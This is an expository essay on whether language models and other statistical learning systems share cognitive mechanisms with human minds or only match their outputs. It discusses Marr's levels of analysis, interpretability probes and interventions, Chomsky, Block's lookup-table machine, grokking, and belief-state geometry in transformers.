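# Do Statistical Learning Systems Reproduce the Mechanisms of Cognition or Only Approximate Its Results?

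## Statistical learning, cognition and mechanism

A statistical learning system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from adjusting many numerical parameters to fit data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known example. Cognition is what minds do with information, including perceiving, remembering, speaking, reasoning and choosing. Language models now produce many of the results that people reach by thinking, but researchers disagree about how. Some hold that a model fitted to human text only imitates the outputs of thought, while others hold that the fitting can produce the same kind of process that occurs in brains.

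A schoolchild and a language model asked for 36 + 48 will both answer 84. The child adds 6 and 8, writes down 4, carries 1 and adds the tens. The model may do the same, but it may also have stored the answer from a page of sums during training, or it may use a method that no school teaches. We therefore cannot tell from the answer alone whether the same kind of process produced it in both cases. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) recall Ned Block's extreme example from 1981 of a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Its replies would be as good as anyone's, but it would only be searching a list. Language models are not literally like this. They memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to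 memorise is limited. Even if a model is not a lookup table, it could still arrive at 84 in many different ways.

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

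Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant that training also adjusts. The function f can be very simple, such as one that keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. It must be nonlinear, because stacked layers of weighted sums alone would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a loss function scores how bad the output is. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

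new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Over millions or billions of examples, these small adjustments produce a network that does the task well. The procedure only scores results and doesn't specify how to do the task, so the engineers who train a network may not know how it works.

For a language model the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the text so far:

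P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A good model assigns a high probability to "be" after "To be or not to". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so the loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. To write text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

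Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original), and refines that vector layer by layer. The central operation is attention. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a relevance score, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for the token is the weighted sum of the values:

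Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a large weight between "it" and "class" carries information about the class into the vector for "it". The original transformer ran eight such operations in parallel in each attention layer. When the model predicts text, a mask sets the weights on all later tokens to zero, so each prediction depends only on earlier tokens.

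Training a network to predict a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample requests with good answers, and on people's rankings of alternative answers. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which lets them solve step-by-step problems that a single pass through the network cannot. "It only predicts the next token" is therefore a poor summary. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring a trained system's limits from its training objective. Someone who reasons this way ignores the later training and mistakes the pressure that shaped the system for a full account of what it does.

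The pressure still affects how the models perform, though. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a gap we would not expect in a child who can count to 30. GPT-4 probably did better with 30 because that number appears more often in written text.

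### Mechanisms and levels

Philosophers of science have settled on defining a mechanism as a set of organised parts whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of the greenhouse effect, whose parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. Atmospheric gases let visible light in but absorb outgoing infrared radiation. What belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon it produces, so the brain has mechanisms of seeing, adding and so on, but no single "mechanism of the brain". In a trained network, the counterpart is a circuit, a part of the network that researchers have shown to cause a particular behaviour. Because "parts" and "activities" can be read strictly or loosely, people who accept this definition still need a test for when two systems share a mechanism.

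The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the vocabulary that most of this debate uses. *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of description for any machine that processes information, and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits our rules for shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and a refund cancels a purchase. The algorithmic level covers how the machine computes, including its representation and its procedure. The choice of representation affects how hard the procedure is; multiplication, for example, is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones. The implementation level covers the physical material.

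| Level | Child with a pencil | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | Addition | Addition | Addition, in the course of predicting text |
| By which algorithm | Digits from right to left, with carrying | Usually the same | In one case, sums on several number circles in parallel |
| In what material | Nerve cells, pencil and paper | Wires and transistors | Computer chips |

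The entry about circles comes from *a geometric calculator* by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. If it holds for this sum, the child shares an algorithm with the register, though in different materials, but shares only the computation with the model. The claim that the model reproduces the mechanism of addition would then be true at the computational level but false at the algorithmic level. The human column also needs evidence, because an adult who remembers that 6 + 8 is 14 isn't carrying out the procedure either.

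A system's errors can help show which algorithm it uses, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes. Both served the same computational theory, but experiments on human perception ruled out the earlier one as the brain's method and supported the later one, at least roughly. For language models, the evidence from errors is mixed. The letter-counting errors look nothing like a person's, but Ku and colleagues also report that GPT-4's probability judgments break the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do. In both cases, for instance, the probabilities given to an event and its opposite fail to add up to one. Because a model can resemble us on one task and not on another, it is probably wrong to look for a single verdict on the whole model.

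What the levels describe is also ambiguous. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier writers applied them to the learning process, so that "the algorithm" meant the rule for updating weights, whereas researchers can now apply them to the trained network. Brains may learn by a rule quite unlike the one engineers use and still end up with procedures for recognising a face that are similar to those of a trained network.

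### Tools for looking inside

An automatic process sets a network's billions of parameters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this makes it hard to tell what any single parameter is for, let alone what procedure the parameters carry out together. Researchers therefore work with activations, the numerical outputs of the network's units for a given input.

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from a neural network's activations. For example, a competent speaker continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural. To test for this information, researchers collect the activations for many sentences whose subject they know to be singular or plural, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the test sentences shows that the activations carry the subject's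 number, but not that the network uses it, since the information might not affect the output.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner cite experiments that erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A finer test starts from an error. If the model wrongly produces a plural verb, and the probe reads "plural" for a singular subject, researchers can shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes. If it does, there is good reason to think that a false internal record of the subject caused the mistake. Tracing many such causal links gives a circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits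 at scale inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

Researchers can't edit a human brain as freely as a network, so they compare the two mostly through encoding models, which are fitted mappings, usually linear, that predict brain recordings from a network's activations. They play a story to people in a scanner, run the same story through a language model and save the activations for each word. Using part of the recordings, they fit weights so that a weighted sum of the activations matches the response at each point in the brain as closely as possible. They then predict the rest of the recordings and measure how well the predictions correlate with the real responses, often as a share of the best score the noise in the data permits. A high score means that the activations contain information that predicts the brain's response. But the method has the same weakness as a probe,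 because two systems can carry the same information even if they computed it differently.

### From Chomsky to the stochastic parrot

The debate over statistics and the mind is much older than these tools. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words reversed, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any English speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky argued that, since presumably nobody had ever uttered either, a statistical model would have to reject both "on identical grounds as equally 'remote' from English". Language Log's *Furious sleeping continues* (2023) reprints the passage.

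This was wrong as a claim about probabilities. It assumed that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything missing from its data, but a method for avoiding this was published in 1953. In *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), Pereira trained a very simple model, which sorts words into 16 classes, on newspaper text. The model assigned Chomsky's grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of its reversal. The linguist Sprouse and colleagues concede that the argument fails for this pair.

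Chomsky also objected that probabilities describe language as we observe it in the world, not the system inside the speaker's head. *Probabilistic Syntax* (Manning, 2003) lists this objection beside the one about zeros. Chomsky returned to the theme in 2011, complaining of a notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data" (quoted in Norvig, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*). Pereira's result does not answer this objection, because a model could rank every sentence correctly by means quite unlike a speaker's.

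In the 1980s, connectionists, including the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, proposed neural networks as theories of the mind, in which knowledge is stored in connection weights rather than explicit rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that such networks either cannot explain how people recombine familiar parts into new thoughts or merely implement a system of symbols and rules.

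The modern sceptical slogan "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how probably they combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. People who talk to each other also have intentions and keep track of what the listener knows, whereas nothing in the training data involved sharing thoughts with a listener. On this view, the output seems coherent because readers supply the intent themselves, as they do with any text in a language they know. Much of the paper concerns harms, including models that entrench the prejudices in their data, easily produced propaganda for extremists,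 and leaks of personal information. Most of those risks would remain even if the thesis about meaning were false.

The thesis conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the system has no communicative intent, which depends heavily on what one takes an intention to be. The second is that its text does not rest on "any model of the world". Bender, Gebru and colleagues inferred this from the training data, but whether a network builds such a model to predict text is a question about the trained network, and probes and interventions can test it.

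### Positions in the dispute

The disagreement is over how statistical learning systems produce their results. By late 2026 hardly anyone argues that they perform badly. Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and AI has since contributed to breakthroughs in research mathematics.

On one view, statistical learning systems only imitate cognition. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, defends this view in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). Quattrociocchi's team asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but the people cited facts and past events, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of wording. Quattrociocchi concludes that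 the models produce their answers by pattern completion. That is a strong conclusion to draw from written justifications, which are also outputs and may not show what caused the ratings. A more careful version of the view makes the testable prediction that models succeed on cases close to their training data and fail to generalise to cases that differ in kind (out-of-distribution generalisation).

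Others think that a trained network can carry out the same computation as a brain, despite being made of a different material. They can cite Marr, who mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable algorithm. If wooden rods can run that algorithm, the material does not matter. This view is hard to support with evidence because researchers who find an orderly circuit in a network must also show that the brain uses the same procedure, and for much of cognition the brain's procedure is unknown.

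Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes AI to be an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human cognitive mechanisms. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she proposes studying it with the methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, who also cannot explain how they think. On this view, the number circles would count as a way of adding, though not the human way. The view avoids treating the human method as the only real one, but it needs some account of what makes a mechanism cognitive, because otherwise a pocket calculator's mechanism would count as cognitive too.

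A last group holds that only living things have cognition, because cognition is part of how an organism keeps itself going in its surroundings. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about consciousness, splits Marr's implementation level into a system's causal structure, the functions of an organism and the organism's coupling to its environment. Someone who thinks cognition depends on the last two can grant that a language model runs exactly the brain's algorithm and still deny that it thinks. No probe or intervention on the network can settle this objection, because it is not about the algorithm. Those who raise it need to explain why being alive should be part of what it takes to add 36 and 48.

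## When two systems share a mechanism

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a conversation machine to show that flawless behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. Its programmers write out every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one of them makes sense. The machine stores these conversations on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The programmers can even write all the replies in the style of one particular person. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

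Block argues that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, and psychologists then discovered that they process information quite differently from us, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He thinks that searching a list rules out intelligence but that many other processes might produce it, and he admits that he has no account of the "richness" that the machine lacks. The machine example therefore shows that we cannot infer a process from behaviour, but it does not give us a test for when two processes are the same. Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right, searching a tape and thinking up a reply are still different mechanisms.

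### Why no real system is a lookup table

Suppose a table has to cover every string of 100 words from a vocabulary of 20,000. Any of the 20,000 words can fill each position, so the number of strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does the same calculation for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and gets 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish. Block uses a much lower, admittedly arbitrary figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. Five such sentences make a 100-word passage, which gives 10⁷⁵ passages, or one for every 100,000 atoms. But an hour's conversation of 100 sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰. As Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the table is finite, but its size grows exponentially with the length of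 the conversation.

None of this worried Block, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. But size matters a great deal for systems that exist. Developers train language models on trillions of words, and even on Block's low estimate there are more than 10⁶⁰ sensible 100-word passages for every word of training text. A model that responds sensibly to new passages people make up must be working out its replies from something far more compact than a list.

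Researchers can watch a small network move from storing answers to working them out. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96, as the hours do on a clock. Within 1,000 training steps the network solved at least 99% of its training problems, but for tens of thousands of steps it solved almost none of the problems held back from training. At around step 79,000, it reached 99% on those too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who had tested the network only on its training problems would have seen the same correct answers throughout and missed that it had acquired a general method.

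A sceptic can accept all this and still say that language models only interpolate. Interpolation means handling cases that the training data support well, whereas extrapolation means handling cases with little or no such support. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a very simple illustration, the V-shaped function y = |x|. Two units are enough to compute it exactly:

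|x| = f(x) + f(−x)

where f keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network that someone builds by hand on this plan is right for every x. Most networks that learn the V from examples between −1 and 1 fit it well there but go wrong outside that range. No test inside the range would tell the two kinds apart. The sceptic thinks that a language model is like the trained network, except that its range covers most of what people have written. As evidence, Millière and Buckner mention that superficial changes to a task's wording or structure can make a model's performance collapse.

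This is a reasonable position, and evidence could refute it, provided the sceptic says beforehand what counts as similar to the training data. Otherwise the sceptic can explain any success as close to the data and any failure as far from it. The correct extrapolation also isn't always obvious. Lehman and Stanley note that a V between −1 and 1 also fits a zigzag that repeats forever, so a network that continued the zigzag would have found a valid regularity, though not the one the tester intended.

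### Matching the parts

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. The match can be incomplete, but there has to be one. Suppose a language model adds 36 and 48 with number circles. It would explain how a child adds only if the circles had counterparts in the child's brain that affected one another in the corresponding way. Without those counterparts, the model would not explain the child's addition even if it predicted every answer.

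It is hard to decide which parts of a network should correspond to which parts of a brain. A network's units do not match neurons one to one, but neither do the neurons of two people match each other that way. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins therefore proposed a more abstract criterion. They first choose a level of description that leaves out much of the biology but is still complete enough to take in a stimulus and produce a response. They then map the model onto a brain by the same principles that neuroscientists use to map one brain onto another. If we have to combine many of Anna's neurons to predict one of Ben's, we may also combine many of the model's units. A good model would then predict Ben's neurons about as well as Anna's neurons do.

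This seems fairer, since it does not require a machine to match people more closely than they match each other. But it depends heavily on the mapping, and the more freely researchers may combine units, the easier it becomes to fit almost anything. The model's units can also predict the neurons while the neurons fail to predict many of the units, in which case the model contains a good deal that the brain lacks.

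Both criteria also need some way of saying what an internal part does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that together are enough for an internal state R to represent some feature z. R must carry information about z, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to z, and R must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The information condition has a standard measure:

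I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the entropy of R, or how surprising its value is on average, and H(R | z) is how surprising it remains once we know z. If the difference is above zero, R carries information about z. This condition is very easy to meet, so the other conditions matter. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer had, but it doesn't represent the ink to a driver who only uses it to find a street. If the driver could use the map only to mop up spilled milk, it wouldn't represent the streets either. In a network, we can test the information condition with a probe, but we need interventions to test the causal role.

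Yetman argues that language models meet these conditions in at least some cases, and so do not rely entirely on memorised text and look-up tables. Sharing an algorithm with people would require more, since two travellers can both use maps and still plan their routes differently.

An older puzzle underlies all these criteria, which is whether physically different systems can carry out the same mental process. Philosophers call such a process multiply realisable. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that an octopus could be hungry or in pain just as we can, although its brain is very unlike ours. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that this argument compares hunger in broad terms, so that people and octopuses match, but compares brains in detail, so that they differ. The brains also have a lot in common when described broadly, and human and octopus hunger differ when described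 in detail.

The same is true of models. If we describe a mechanism only as "turns two numbers into their sum", then a child, a cash register and a language model all share it. If we describe every neuron, no two children add in the same way, and perhaps even one child never adds the same way twice. So we can't say whether two systems share a mechanism until we choose which phenomenon to explain and how much detail to include. A sensible description has just enough detail to predict what errors the system makes, how long it takes, and how damage or new learning affects it. For example, "works from right to left and carries" predicts that children will make more mistakes on sums with many carries, which "adds" does not. Our interests affect which description we choose, but once we have chosen, whether two systems match it is a question of fact.

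### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The software then produced mutated offspring of the networks that drew them. For the second, the researchers trained a network with the same layout in the usual way, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, and because each shows its network's output for every possible input, no further test of the outputs could distinguish the networks.

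Internally, the two networks differ a great deal. The researchers displayed each unit's activity across all the pixels as a small image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network is a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the trained network it distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that ought to be independent interfere with each other.

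An orderly feature in the trained network could be spread over many units and so have been missed. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at combinations of units and also shifted many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still produced disorder, while the bred one still produced meaningful variations.

The difference has practical effects once the networks learn something new. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on one part of their task, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured how much the networks forgot of the rest. Networks with the orderly kind of organisation forgot substantially less, as long as the new material suited that organisation. Two systems that behave identically can therefore behave differently after further learning, which matters for any comparison with people, who keep learning all their lives.

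The patchwork that ordinary training can produce is avoidable. Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that rewards regular, compressible activity in the first. The picture of a butterfly came out nearly identical, but the network's internal structure was much more regular. On the division problems, the best version of the method reached a general solution in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps.

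It is less clear how far any of this applies to language models, since each skull network draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues also report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up some pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. That looks like a fractured way of counting, but it is only a handful of trials on an old model. They also liken the bred network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that imitates it. This comparison assumes that brains are organised in the orderly way, which the skull networks can't establish.

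### From prediction to explanation

Much of the case for shared mechanisms rests on models that predict brain activity. In 2023 the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin pointed out that inferring a shared mechanism from such predictions commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A model that worked as the brain does would predict brain activity, but it doesn't follow that every model that predicts brain activity works that way. A quartz watch, for example, predicts the position of a pendulum clock's hands very well without having a pendulum.

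Scientists can reply that they never meant to offer a proof. Successful predictions can still count as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after = odds before × P(success | same mechanism) / P(success | different mechanism)

The reply is fair, but its conclusion depends on the last term. If models that work in quite different ways would predict the recordings about equally well, the fraction is close to one and the success is almost no evidence about mechanism. Stronger evidence would be a correct prediction that models with rival mechanisms would get wrong.

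Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, use Ptolemy to show that a false theory can predict accurately, as his system of circles upon circles did for the motions of the planets. They also cite a modern example in which researchers trained networks on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. Serre and Pavlick have similar doubts about Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments.

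*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts fMRI recordings, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow, of people watching films or listening to stories. It takes activations from existing AI models of text, sound and video, and another transformer turns them into a predicted response across the brain. The training sets contain about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people, and the test sets cover another 695 people. On the test set with the clearest signal, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation between a typical participant's own recording and that average. Given pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, the model also predicted activity in the regions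 that neuroscientists already associate with each.

TRIBE v2's predictions could be very useful for planning experiments, but they are weak evidence that the AI models inside it work as brains do. Correctly predicting that a region will respond to faces does not explain how the region recognises them. The transformer on top of the AI models learned from brain recordings, and it is flexible enough to produce some of the match with brain activity itself. In the simulated vision experiments, the response peaks five seconds after a picture appears, while neurons fire within milliseconds, so many different processes could produce the same slow response. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge the limits of fMRI and add that the model treats the brain as a passive observer rather than as something that produces behaviour.

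Serre and Pavlick think prediction can lead to explanation. Researchers would have to work out which computations the predictive model performs, turn these into a hypothesis about the brain and test it. Their example comes from language models, where adding one direction to the activations for "good" produces "bad" and adding another produces "bueno". If human concepts have a similar geometry, simple arithmetic on patterns of brain activity should recover the same relations, a prediction that an experiment could refute. The equivalent for TRIBE v2 would be to find out how it distinguishes a face from a place and then look for that procedure in recordings of neurons. Serre and Pavlick see no guarantee of a match, because evolution and development shaped the brain's mechanisms under constraints that a network doesn't face when it is simply made bigger. They suggest building some of those constraints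 into the models.

### Arguments against dismissal

Sceptics make logical mistakes too. One is the redescription fallacy, described in the previous section, of inferring a trained system's limits from its training objective. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, mock this inference by applying it to people. Evolution selected us for leaving descendants, so by this reasoning we are "just next-child producers". People are complicated, so a simple objective can evidently produce a complicated system.

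A sceptic has two good answers. First, designs and objectives do sometimes settle what a system can do. Millière and Buckner themselves note that complexity theory gives provable limits on what a transformer can compute under particular constraints. Second, the joke about children rebuts a bad argument, but Hussain and colleagues make no positive case that language models have cognition. Evolution worked on bodies in a rich environment, as they concede, and it may have favoured cognition more strongly than text prediction does. The training objective rewards whatever predicts text, whether a shortcut or a general method, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which it learned. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude from such work that a single model contains both, with compact general circuits running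 alongside memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb. They regard this mixture as a difference from human cognition.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a broader pattern, in which people who are convinced that some kind of being cannot think see it do something that would count as thinking in anyone else, and then reclassify this as imitation. Gilestro finds this pattern in the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet of the eighteenth century, and in research on animals. Bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen moved, so they were not simply copying. Gilestro complains that people still explain such findings away as reflex, and proposes asking sceptics to commit, before the results come in, to a test that would change their minds. The test must be one that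 someone could run, and it must count equally for people and animals.

The demand is reasonable, but it weakens scepticism about intelligence more than scepticism about mechanism. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments, and lists objections about "how rather than what" among the warning signs. But whether two systems share a mechanism is a question about how they work. Gilestro also allows that a single objection of this kind can be valid, and imitation does sometimes occur. Block's machine would be a case of it, and the trained skull may be another. A sceptic about addition can easily meet the demand. The sceptic might agree to concede that a model adds as a schoolchild does if it has an internal state for the carried digit, if changing that state changes the next column of the answer accordingly, and if its mistakes, like a child's,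 are concentrated in sums with many carries. Someone who believes that the model already adds this way should accept the same test.

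## What learning to predict builds inside a model

Training rewards shortcuts as well as general methods, but there is a strong argument that relying on shortcuts limits how well a network can predict. If a source has hidden states that affect its output, predicting it as well as possible requires working out which state it is probably in from its output so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a bold version of this idea from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. The paper treats this as a natural intuition but not a formal one, and tests an exact version of it on small networks.

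### Working out a hidden state

Suppose a stranger behind a curtain has two coins and keeps tossing one of them and calling out the result. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after every toss there is a 10% chance that the stranger swaps coins. The coin in use is the hidden state. Statisticians call this kind of source a hidden Markov model, meaning that the odds of the next hidden state depend only on the present one.

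The best a listener can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state, though a machine can keep one as easily as a person. For each possible token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i produces x and then moves to state j. If η is the row of current beliefs, Bayes' rule gives the new beliefs after x:

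new η = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

For heads, the row for coin A is (0.8 × 0.9, 0.8 × 0.1) = (0.72, 0.08), and the row for coin B is (0.2 × 0.1, 0.2 × 0.9) = (0.02, 0.18). A listener who starts with no idea has beliefs (0.5, 0.5). If the first toss is heads, multiplying gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26). The probability that the next toss is also heads is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

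| Tosses so far | Belief that coin A is in use for the next toss | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The last two rows both contain two heads and one tail but require different predictions, so a listener who only counted heads could not tell them apart. A listener who keeps the belief can forget everything else, because even after a thousand tosses that one number contains all the information the past provides about the future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this property to define a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does.

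The definition refers to the whole future because information that doesn't help predict the next token may be needed to predict later ones. Suppose a source repeatedly produces two random binary digits, followed by a 0 if they match or a 1 if they differ. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but a learner that discards it can only guess the third.

These ideas come from computational mechanics, a branch of complexity science that began with the study of how well chaotic systems can be predicted. It treats two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A predictor that merges histories that are not equivalent will eventually make worse predictions. Computational mechanics also shows that predicting a source is usually harder than generating its output. The stranger needs only two states to produce the tosses, but the listener's belief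 can take infinitely many values.

### Beliefs in a trained transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the source is in consists of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotting the correct belief after every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The transformer received only the tokens, but when the researchers fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the three probabilities, the fractal appeared in the map's outputs.

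Because the map combines 64 numbers, Shai and colleagues checked whether the fitting itself had produced the fractal. They fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and applied it to the rest, and the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually as the model trained.

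They ran the same test with the source that produces digits in threes. Distances between the network's activations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token. Here the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

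The mathematical guarantee applies to recurrent networks, which must carry everything they will need in their internal state. A transformer can access the earlier tokens at every step, so it is much less obvious that it has to store a belief. One transformer with hand-set weights even solves the digit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues found that ordinary training nonetheless produces a linear representation of them.

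A linear map of this kind is a probe, so it cannot show that the network uses the beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) predicts the effect of an intervention: if researchers set the internal state to "coin A", the network should give heads a probability of exactly 80%. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues ran such a test on transformers trained on two hidden processes that respond to each other. They took the belief about one process from a different sequence and inserted it into the activations. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief, and partial edits produced predictions in between. This is good evidence that the beliefs causally affect the network's predictions, although the method failed on some of the sources they tried.

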